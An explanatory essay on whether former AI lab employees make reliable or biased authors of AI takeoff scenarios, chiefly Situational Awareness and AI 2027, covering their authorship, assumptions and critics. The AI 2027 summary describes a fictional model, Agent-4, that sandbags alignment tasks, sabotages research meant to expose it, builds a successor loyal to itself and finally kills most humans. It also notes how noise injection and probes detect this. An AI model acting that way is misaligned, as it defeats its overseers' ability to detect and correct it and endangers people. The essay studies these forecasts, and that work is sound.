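# Former AI lab employees as authors of AI takeoff scenarios

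## The authors and their scenarios

An AI takeoff scenario is a dated account of how artificial intelligence might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few years or even months. Two have found readers well outside the field. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page essay. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a narrative that runs almost month by month, and US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Kokotajlo left the same year because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In both scenarios, the decisive research begins inside American AI companies, largely out of public view. Having worked at such a company may make someone a better guide to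 an AI takeoff, or a biased one.

A former lab employee knows how researchers spend their days, what they wait for, and how far the models used inside the lab are ahead of the ones on sale. That person has also picked up colleagues' expectations, and may have a grievance or a financial stake. Aschenbrenner claims in his essay that "perhaps a few hundred" people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and he counts himself among them. Axios cautioned in its summary of the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), that he was by then an AI investor and so "not a disinterested party".

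### How a takeoff could run inside one company

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. One of its main inputs is computing power, or compute. Researchers use training compute to produce the final model and experimental compute to run smaller trials that test which ideas work. Research automation means that AI systems do this work, including writing the code, running the experiments and choosing which ones to run. If AI systems take over enough of the research, AI capabilities may start to rise much faster, in a period called a takeoff.

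A company can also use a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment makes an in-house takeoff conceivable, meaning one that happens mostly within one developer and on models the public has not seen.

In a hypothetical example, a company's researchers need twelve months to develop a new generation of models. The new models let them work one and a half times as fast, so the next generation takes eight months. If that generation lets them work at three times their original speed, the one after it takes four. Progress keeps accelerating only while each generation speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. The supply of chips also limits progress, since adding a thousand automated programmers does not add compute for experiments.

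*AI 2027* describes a large increase in coding labor that produces a much smaller increase in the speed of AI progress. In the text reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods, becomes only four times as fast. Better algorithms have historically supplied about half of all AI progress and more compute the other half, so the overall rate roughly doubles.

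Labor uplift is how many times faster a company's staff do their own work because of AI. Acceleration is how many times faster the company's AI progress is than its historical rate. It is usually much smaller than labor uplift, partly because researchers have to wait for experiments and partly because progress also depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and reading their results. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected research taste to be harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

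### Kokotajlo before and after OpenAI

Kokotajlo wrote scenarios before he joined OpenAI. In August 2021 he posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which he had written for a workshop on such "vignettes". He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group that, he wrote in the post, wanted a collection of vignettes for its strategy discussions. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He objected to picking an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do. He wrote in the post that he intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he stopped at 2026 and later admitted that he had "chickened out".

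*AI 2027* supplies the continuation that the 2021 post lacked, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it in much the same way. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo therefore had this method, and expected fast AI progress, before he worked at OpenAI. Much of the scenario's picture of AI also predates his time there, since the 2021 post already included $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

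His job there was also unusual for an AI researcher. He sat on the governance team and wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. The job probably gave him a closer view of how a lab plans and makes decisions than of how quickly a given training method improves, though anyone working there would have heard a good deal about that too.

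After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which he leads. *AI 2027* was its first large publication. In July 2026, he and five co-authors followed it with *AI 2040*, in which they propose, rather than forecast, an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Aschenbrenner and *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024. He says it did so because he had shared a document on safety research with outside experts for comment; OpenAI regarded this as a leak of sensitive information.

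Aschenbrenner and OpenAI also disagree about whether a security memo contributed to his firing. He says the company told him at the time that the memo was a major reason, and OpenAI says it had nothing to do with the firing, according to the copy of his Wikipedia article in Autismit Wiki's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He released his essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*) and launched an investment firm focused on AGI alongside it.

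*Situational Awareness* extrapolates from recent AI progress to a scenario for the rest of the decade. Aschenbrenner starts from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in which he says OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. In his account, training compute grows roughly threefold a year, algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate, and what he calls "unhobbling" turns chatbots into agents that can carry out work on their own. If these trends continue to 2027, they could bring another jump of the same size and produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job. The labs then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and reach superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, by the end of the decade. Meanwhile, they spend enormous sums on data centers and power,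 and guard their secrets so poorly that China can take them. The US government eventually recognizes the stakes. By 2027 or 2028, as described in the chapter *IV. The Project*, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, and its core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. The United States and its allies then have to win the race against authoritarian states and keep superintelligence out of the hands of others.

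By his own account, Aschenbrenner relied little on secrets from inside a lab. He writes that he used public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". The gossip matters to his argument in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. There he accepts that a millionfold increase in research effort will not make progress a million times faster, because experimental compute stays limited, which he calls the most important bottleneck. He settles on a speedup of about ten times.

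He bases that figure partly on conversations. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could save three to ten times the compute on most projects. An intern at a frontier lab told him about repeatedly proposing experiments to a senior researcher who could already predict the results. These remarks are relevant, and someone outside the industry would have trouble collecting them. But they are a few recollections from people he happened to know, and the speed of takeoff in his scenario depends heavily on the figure they help support.

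His time at OpenAI changed his mind about the government's role in AGI. He describes himself as a believer in the private sector who would almost never call for heavy government involvement in technology, and says he thought the same way about AGI until he joined a lab. What he saw there persuaded him that startups are not equipped to handle superintelligence. This is about as clear an example as either text offers of employment changing an author's conclusion rather than confirming it.

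### The team behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo is the only one of the five named authors whose published biography includes a job at a frontier AI company. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. He co-founded the website AI Digest and researched the robustness of AI systems. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Romeo Dean was finishing a joint bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard and had held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his announcement there, *Introducing AI 2027*, he describes himself as a part-time volunteer and lists one more member of the project, Jonas Vollmer, whose venture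 capital firm had invested early in Anthropic.

The outsiders did most of the drafting. Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he wrote a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level story. Lifland and Larsen worked on every part of the scenario, and Lifland later concentrated on the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Dean handled compute and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

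The year in the title, however, came from Kokotajlo, the former insider. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. That estimate had moved somewhat later by publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and the rest of the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Their own medians for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding ranged from 2028 to 2030. The introduction lists "experience at OpenAI" as one of five things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. That experience seems to have had more than an equal share of influence on the dates, if only because the others built the scenario around Kokotajlo's estimate.

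"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain focuses its models on AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those the company tried to train into it, and that it is sabotaging research that might reveal this. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide what to do. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4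 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor gains the US government's trust and reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the AI that both sides have adopted kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing to use Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down, takes over most of its American rivals' compute, and builds models whose reasoning people can read and which turn out to be aligned.

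Lifland said the team spent some time looking for a happier ending that relied less on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not write one that seemed realistic. The AI Futures Project has since relaxed another of its assumptions. In its variant *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it.

### Current insiders and close neighbors

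Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner are former insiders, meaning that they used to work at a frontier AI company. Some current insiders also publish forecasts, including the heads of two of these companies. At the start of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a blog post that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to turn to superintelligence (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in 2024. In a later statement, he expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. *AI 2027* borrows the phrase in the June 2027 part of its scenario.

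Former employees are not the only ones who predict early dates. The writers differ more in how far they take their scenarios. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called Amodei's essay commendable, but noted that he predicts a century of technological progress within a decade while trying to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and telling those who expect more to "touch grass". Their own scenario starts from a similar level of AI and continues to a takeoff, a loss of control and, in one branch, human extinction.

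Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander belong in neither group. They have not worked at any of the companies but are socially close to them, and a forecaster in this circle can hear a great deal about life inside the labs. When the Times visited, Lifland and Kokotajlo shared a small room at Constellation, a Berkeley co-working space that houses several AI safety organizations. Both had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned about AI. More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's acknowledgments include Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team, and the "few hundred people" he describes are connected by a city and an outlook as much as by an employer.

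This makes the effect of employment hard to isolate. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that superhuman AI could come in 2027, but their agreement may come from public trends, from what Kokotajlo saw at OpenAI, or from years of talking to the same people, and readers cannot separate the three in a jointly written text. People who build AI for a living also don't all share the same view. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, reviewed *AI 2027* for the Times article and said that the forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing.

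## What the scenarios put inside the company and what they leave outside

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI may have influenced who makes the decisions in *AI 2027*. A writer with a lab-centric bias would treat one company's internal choices as decisive and the rest of the world as background. Much of *AI 2027* takes place inside OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, but the US government also has a lot of power, which it mostly uses late in the story.

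### Who decides in *AI 2027*

Much of the plot depends on OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, which Kokotajlo and colleagues give it in a parenthetical remark that includes the words "We imagine". In August 2027 OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent. Other American companies together have about 50 percent, more than twice OpenBrain's share, yet they do very little. In July they release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They realize they are falling behind and push for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on its side.

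OpenBrain makes the next big decision on its own. In January 2027 its leaders decide not to release Agent-2, its best model. Their official reason is that the model is dangerous, but they also want to use it for their own research. AI safety researchers had worried for years that a company might speed up its research internally and leave everyone else unable to follow what was happening. OpenBrain's leaders use this worry as a reason not to inform the public. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Only ten of those employees work on alignment.

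OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This is a large claim to put in a footnote, and the next months of the story depend on it. The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain, but his advisors from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security requirements. By August the White House doesn't yet have a say in how OpenBrain uses its models, but it is wiretapping the company's employees, drawing up plans to seize the data centers of trailing companies, and asking the Pentagon how it would attack Chinese ones.

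China acts earlier and more forcefully. In mid-2026 its leader begins nationalizing AI research, and the government builds a huge, well-guarded computing site at a nuclear power plant. Its spies steal Agent-2 the following February. But nearly everything China does is a response to OpenBrain, whether stealing from the company, trying to catch up or asking Washington for a treaty. American officials ignore the first requests. Before the "race" ending, China matters most as an argument inside OpenBrain, whose managers feel they can't pause because China's leading AI developer is only two months behind. In that ending, the Chinese leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public wants talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

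The discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned also happens inside OpenBrain. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been trying to do them badly. Rough probes of what Agent-4 is thinking about also pick up a lot about deception and AI takeover. Outsiders can't run either test because they don't have the model. OpenBrain does let outside evaluators examine a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, but only a week before its release.

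The public first hears of Agent-4 through the leaked memo in October. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by setting up the joint committee with OpenBrain. It also considers replacing the company's CEO but backs off after intense protests by employees. This resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman. Kokotajlo worked there at the time, but the events were widely reported, so the scene didn't require inside knowledge.

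Both endings follow from the same leak and the same public anger. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending, partly because of public pressure, and 6–4 against in the other, so two changed votes would reverse either result. Public opinion affects the outcome in this scenario only through that committee.

The "slowdown" ending gives outsiders more to do. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its alignment expertise about fivefold and reduces groupthink. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively close the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The government's intervention therefore enlarges the leading company, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The rivals' leaders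 cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project, and five to ten executives then share control with roughly as many officials, including the president.

### Which details needed an insider?

Some passages seem to come from someone who has worked at a lab. Many of them could also have come from public sources.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments. Romeo Dean wrote the scenario's compute forecast, according to a list of the project's publications from SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals. Kokotajlo could have corrected Dean's numbers, but an outsider was able to produce figures that look like they came from an internal budget.

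Research taste is a harder case. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite two public papers, one on an "AI co-scientist" and one on using language models to generate research ideas, as evidence that AI systems already had some taste. They could not learn from either paper how much taste varies among a company's scientists, or how much faster a lab would move if everyone had the taste of its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate these quantities in the takeoff forecast they wrote together. They assume that AI would need much better taste than the best humans to speed up research more than about 25 times, because compute limits how many experiments it can run. An employee would have impressions about such things that an outsider lacks, though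 Kokotajlo and Lifland call their estimates highly uncertain.

Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, makes the same job sound easier. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls the work of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward": read the literature, think of a question, run an experiment, interpret it and repeat. He points out how simple some of the field's biggest advances were, such as adding a normalization step to a network or fixing a mistake in an earlier study of how models scale. Those examples all come from published research. He and Kokotajlo both expected AI to automate the job by about 2027, but Kokotajlo's team treats taste as the last part to be automated.

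The gap between internal and released models is central to the plot and to the idea of an in-house takeoff, and public evidence of it was easy to find. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Kokotajlo and his co-authors make a similar point about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors put OpenAI's real lead at more than a month because OpenAI "likely had been working on o1 for many months". The word "likely" suggests inference rather than inside knowledge, though it may also reflect discretion, since a former employee can't always repeat what he knows.

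"AI 2027" is similarly careful about "neuralese", a technique that lets a model reason in long strings of numbers instead of readable text. In the scenario, neuralese helps produce Agent-3 and makes the model's thoughts much harder to check. The portion that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum traces the idea to a 2024 paper from Meta and says that, to the writers' knowledge, none of the leading companies had yet used it in a frontier model. Readers might trust that statement slightly more because one of the writers had worked at OpenAI, though he had left about a year earlier.

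Kokotajlo's experience is easier to see in how people at OpenBrain behave. The CEO "feigns neutrality" in the debate over Agent-4, then proposes a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. Managers say they take safety concerns seriously but leave it to the people who are worried to prove their case. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so British officials never see the internal models. Researchers share houses with people from competing labs and talk at parties, which makes secrets hard to keep. None of this required confidential documents, and a well-connected person in Berkeley could have learned most of it. But Kokotajlo would have had reason to think about such things at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher, according to the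 AI Futures Project's *About Us*.

The existence of a public source doesn't prove that the team relied on it. Kokotajlo may have learned something at work and then looked for a paper he was free to cite. But readers can use a public source to check the claim without trusting him.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and the missing outsider

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, before he worked at OpenAI, which allows a comparison with his later work. It has no equivalent of OpenBrain. Several companies build large models, and many of the important events happen outside them. Astral Codex Ten reviewed some of its predictions, which concern governments and the public as much as any lab: American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 (they came in late 2022), an AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 (also late 2022), and a rise in AI-generated propaganda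 that didn't happen.

The comparison is limited because the 2021 story ends before a takeoff begins. *AI 2027* also has several competitors with good models in early 2026, and OpenBrain leaves them far behind only in 2027. Kokotajlo never published the 2021 story's account of 2027. He was already familiar with the idea of a single leading project before *AI 2027*, since the Center on Long-Term Risk's page for *What 2026 looks like* uses the term "unipolar takeoff", meaning a takeoff that one project dominates.

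Still, the two scenarios overlap for about a year and a half, from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and *AI 2027* already follows one company from the inside by late 2025. Kokotajlo's job may have caused this change in focus. But by 2025 he also had co-authors, ChatGPT had made a few companies famous, and he was writing toward a takeoff, which he had left out of the earlier scenario. The earlier scenario is therefore weak evidence about why he came to focus on one company.

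A takeoff scenario by people who had never worked at a lab would make a better comparison, but their backgrounds would have to be clear. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a set of AI scenarios, but its description of the team, which mentions foresight experience in the EU and elsewhere, doesn't rule out lab experience. The team held structured feedback sessions with independent experts. It also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so its work isn't fully independent of Kokotajlo's.

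The clearest evidence about outsiders therefore comes from *AI 2027*. The four authors who hadn't worked at a lab did most of the drafting and were evidently comfortable with a story about one company. So people can find such a story plausible without lab experience, though these four might not have written it without Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision.

### Former insiders with different answers

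Aschenbrenner's scenario is evidence against the idea that working at OpenAI leads people to see companies as the main decision-makers. He expects the labs to automate AI research and the state to take control soon afterward. He writes that the few people who understand what is coming may go down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, physicists who worked on the American nuclear weapons program. The comparison fits his scenario, in which a small group of technical people sees the danger early and the government then builds a national project. He suggests that the labs' relationship with the Defense Department might come to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Other countries appear mostly as allies, rivals, thieves of secrets or possible sites for data centers, and Europe hardly appears.

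In *AI 2027*, the president rejects nationalization in February 2027, but in the "slowdown" ending the government merges the leading labs into something close to Aschenbrenner's project. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "soft nationalization", and they worry more than Aschenbrenner does about who would be in charge of it. In their scenario, some members of the new leadership fantasize about taking over the world, and the committee makes everyone's conversations with the AI visible to all its members so that nobody can secretly use it against the others. Aschenbrenner worries more about China getting there first, and he rejects a pause for that reason.

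Paul Christiano, who researched alignment at OpenAI until early 2021, set out his views in November 2026 in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes them briefly. Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon and could take over within six to twelve months. He wants development to stop until alignment and security are in a much better state. His timing is even more alarming than that of *AI 2027*, where AI takes a little over three years to go from automating coding to killing almost everyone.

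Christiano had left OpenAI more than five years earlier, so what he saw there can't explain his new dates. Mowshowitz presents the talks as one of several reactions to a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. He puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and considers a full loss of human control that year realistic but unlikely. Christiano's warning is therefore better evidence of how one experienced researcher read the news in late 2026 than of what people learn by working at OpenAI.

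The three former OpenAI employees agree that AI may soon become extremely powerful, but they disagree about who should control it. Aschenbrenner wants the American government to take over and win, while Christiano wants everyone to stop. Kokotajlo's team wrote one story in which a committee makes the crucial choice. In their later scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China strike a verified deal.

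### How the team wrote and tested the story

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had several ways to catch mistakes that came from one person's point of view. The most basic was to rewrite the scenario repeatedly, since they could give the government or a rival a larger part in each new draft.

Kokotajlo and colleagues first finished the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them. For the "slowdown" ending, they went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, so they chose the broad result before working out the events. In 2021 Kokotajlo had objected to stories that authors arrange to reach a particular ending, and the "slowdown" branch is at least partly such a story. Its rescue through one enlarged company is therefore weaker evidence of what the team expected than the events before the vote are.

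Tabletop exercises, in which people play companies, governments and other actors and decide what to do as events unfold, were another check. According to the *AI 2027* home page, about 25 exercises informed the scenario. Elsewhere, the AI Futures Project gives that number as "more than a dozen" and says the team has run more than 30 in all. Each takes four hours and has eight to fourteen players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

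Most games ended with superintelligence, which sometimes followed human intentions and sometimes didn't. In some, governments were "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. Every game included cyberattacks, China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few games escalated to a world war. These games would have given the team plenty of reasons to take the outside world seriously, which probably explains why the White House and China have such detailed plans in the later chapters.

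But every game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose this moment as the last point in the scenario that it thinks feels close to a robust prediction. Players can therefore show what a government might do once a company is that far ahead. The games don't test the assumptions that give OpenBrain its central place, which are that a company would get that far ahead and that officials wouldn't step in a year earlier.

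The team also collected comments from more than 100 people. It lists Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about rapid AI progress, the economist Anton Korinek, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and several former OpenAI employees, such as Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Steven Adler. Commenting doesn't imply agreement, and the list doesn't show whose objections changed the text. Readers of a finished draft can easily point out that a number is too high or that the Pentagon buys software differently, but it is harder for them to persuade five authors to write about someone else.

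The team did look for independent views. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. David Abecassis, an early commenter, wrote an alternative branch. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. An outsider who thought OpenBrain's role was far too large could earn the most by writing such a scenario.

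The AI Futures Project later reconsidered OpenBrain's lead. It added two close competitors in its 2026 variant because several real companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of that year. Events may have done more to correct the assumption of OpenBrain's lead than the drafts and exercises had. The three main actors in the variant are still AI companies.

*AI 2027* gives one company most of the information and many of the early decisions, and close reading can't show whether that is a mistake. If a lab does build its most important models in secret, an accurate story has to spend a lot of time inside that lab, and Congress will have little to do because it won't know what is going on. A writer who overestimates his old workplace could produce the same story. But events can test the AI Futures Project's view that major government intervention is unlikely before a company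 has built an automated research engineer.

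## Arguments about the authors' careers, loyalties and money

Some critics have looked for bias in the authors' backgrounds rather than in the scenarios' plots. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund that makes money when investors become more optimistic about AI. Both facts seem relevant, but they support different complaints, because a job at an AI company could influence a later forecast in several ways.

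Selection, immersion, interest and access could each help explain why a former AI lab employee predicts early dates for powerful AI. People who already expect it soon are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to build it, so the employee may have held that view before taking the job. After years among colleagues who share an assumption, an employee may forget that it is an assumption. A former employee may also have shares, a fund or a reputation that would gain if people believed the forecast. Finally, employees may know things that outsiders don't, such as how good the unreleased models are.

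Access is the only reason to trust a former insider more than an equally careful outsider, and what the insider learned goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in between. Selection makes having worked at a lab nearly worthless as evidence, since it mostly shows who applied. Immersion and interest are reasons for distrust. Immersion is harder to deal with, because an author can sell or disclose his shares but can't disclose an assumption he has stopped noticing.

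Happy employees mostly stay, so former insiders who publish warnings are probably more likely than lab employees in general to have fallen out with their employer.

### The charge that *AI 2027* is a funding pitch

The most detailed case against the authors is the blogger SE Gyges's August 2025 essay "AGI: Probably Not 2027", which starts with OpenAI's finances. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was trying to raise $40 billion more. Gyges estimated that it would run out of money by 2030 unless it changed course or found new investors. Strong competitors keep it from raising prices much, so investors have to believe that future research will earn far more than today's products.

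In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion by October 2027 and has revenue of $191 billion a year. To reach these figures, the scenario assumes that one company stays ahead of its rivals, good benchmark scores turn into useful work, coding assistants greatly speed up research, and compute matters more than almost anything else. It also includes a race with China, which Gyges considers a good way to get money from Washington and avoid regulation. Gyges estimates that the doubtful assumptions, if true, would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI.

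Gyges puts all this under the heading of greed, but doesn't think OpenAI paid anyone or that Kokotajlo is knowingly promoting the company. Instead, Gyges says Kokotajlo is "completely unable to see outside their narrative", and argues that spending years working out how OpenAI could win would affect how anyone thinks, including someone who rejected much of what the company said about itself.

Defenders replied that Kokotajlo held similar views before he joined OpenAI. One acquaintance remembered discussing them with him at the time, and his 2021 scenario is public. Gyges answered that plenty of people believed AI would eventually improve itself, but that *AI 2027* has a much more specific technical and business setting, which Kokotajlo probably didn't have in mind before 2022. In Gyges's view, Kokotajlo already had the general expectation but got the details from OpenAI.

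Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows that he expected fast progress before he joined OpenAI, but a company like OpenBrain appeared only in his later work, which fits Gyges's suspicion.

The defenders also pointed out that most of the authors never worked at OpenAI. Gyges replied that the company's view of AI probably has more believers outside the company than inside, and that the criticism would have been basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked there. But if outsiders pick up the same assumptions just as easily, Kokotajlo's job explains little, and the complaint is about a whole industry's way of thinking.

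Gyges's best evidence of bias is that *AI 2027* settles nearly every open question the way OpenAI would prefer, which Gyges doubts could happen by chance. Much of this has a simpler explanation, because a story that reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 needs benchmark scores to be meaningful and coding tools to speed up research, whoever writes it. OpenBrain's lead is more worrying because a fast takeoff doesn't need it. Several companies could automate research at about the same time, as they do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant. Gyges's suspicion seems reasonable here, though it doesn't show where the assumption came from.

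Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they aim to predict accurately and hope the events in their scenario won't happen. In the preface to the PDF edition, they add that they have no desire to hype AI. Gyges responded that readers still took the scenario as a story about beating China. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Another commenter thought it was a success that a vice president would even consider a pause. The disclaimers are a good answer to an accusation of deliberate hype, but Gyges hadn't made that accusation. Vance's remarks are evidence about the scenario's influence but not about its accuracy.

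### Is OpenBrain OpenAI?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. Gyges calls it a lightly fictionalized OpenAI, and the details mostly support this. A chart of training compute in the scenario runs from GPT-3 and GPT-4, both OpenAI models, to OpenBrain's Agent-1. OpenBrain calls the rules for its models a "Spec". In a note in the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that this is OpenAI's word and that Anthropic uses "Constitution". In another note, they define OpenBrain's alignment team as whoever is working on the problems that the Superalignment team, Aschenbrenner's old group at OpenAI, had been trying to solve.

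One defender of the scenario objected that the story would work as written with a different company in the lead. Gyges doubted this because Google, which has plenty of cash, would be more likely to keep a greatly improved model for its own use than to sell it. OpenBrain's business details do seem to be based on OpenAI, but its role in the plot is more general, since any company with a big enough lead could hide a model and use it for research. In early 2025, a writer with no connection to OpenAI might well have based a fictional leading AI company on it too.

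*AI 2027* would also be a strange pitch, since in one ending OpenBrain builds the AI that kills almost everyone. Gyges answers that people who leave a religion tend to keep most of its beliefs, and that the frightening ending resembles a dissenter's warning that the church has grown too greedy. The "slowdown" ending, in which the government closes OpenBrain's rivals and sells it their compute, would benefit the company greatly. But if flattering passages count as the pitch and unflattering ones as dissent from it, Gyges's theory could probably explain any scenario about a leading AI company.

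### OpenAI's exit agreements and Kokotajlo's equity

When Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for many people was worth millions of dollars.

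The journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed some of the paperwork for Vox. According to excerpts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the documents in two cases expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people gave in. When one former employee refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Sam Altman later said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

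Kokotajlo didn't sign. His equity was worth about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. At the time he believed he had given up the equity. He may well have kept it after Altman's reversal, and Gyges assumes that he still owns some stock or options. Even if he did keep it, he took a very large risk by refusing to sign.

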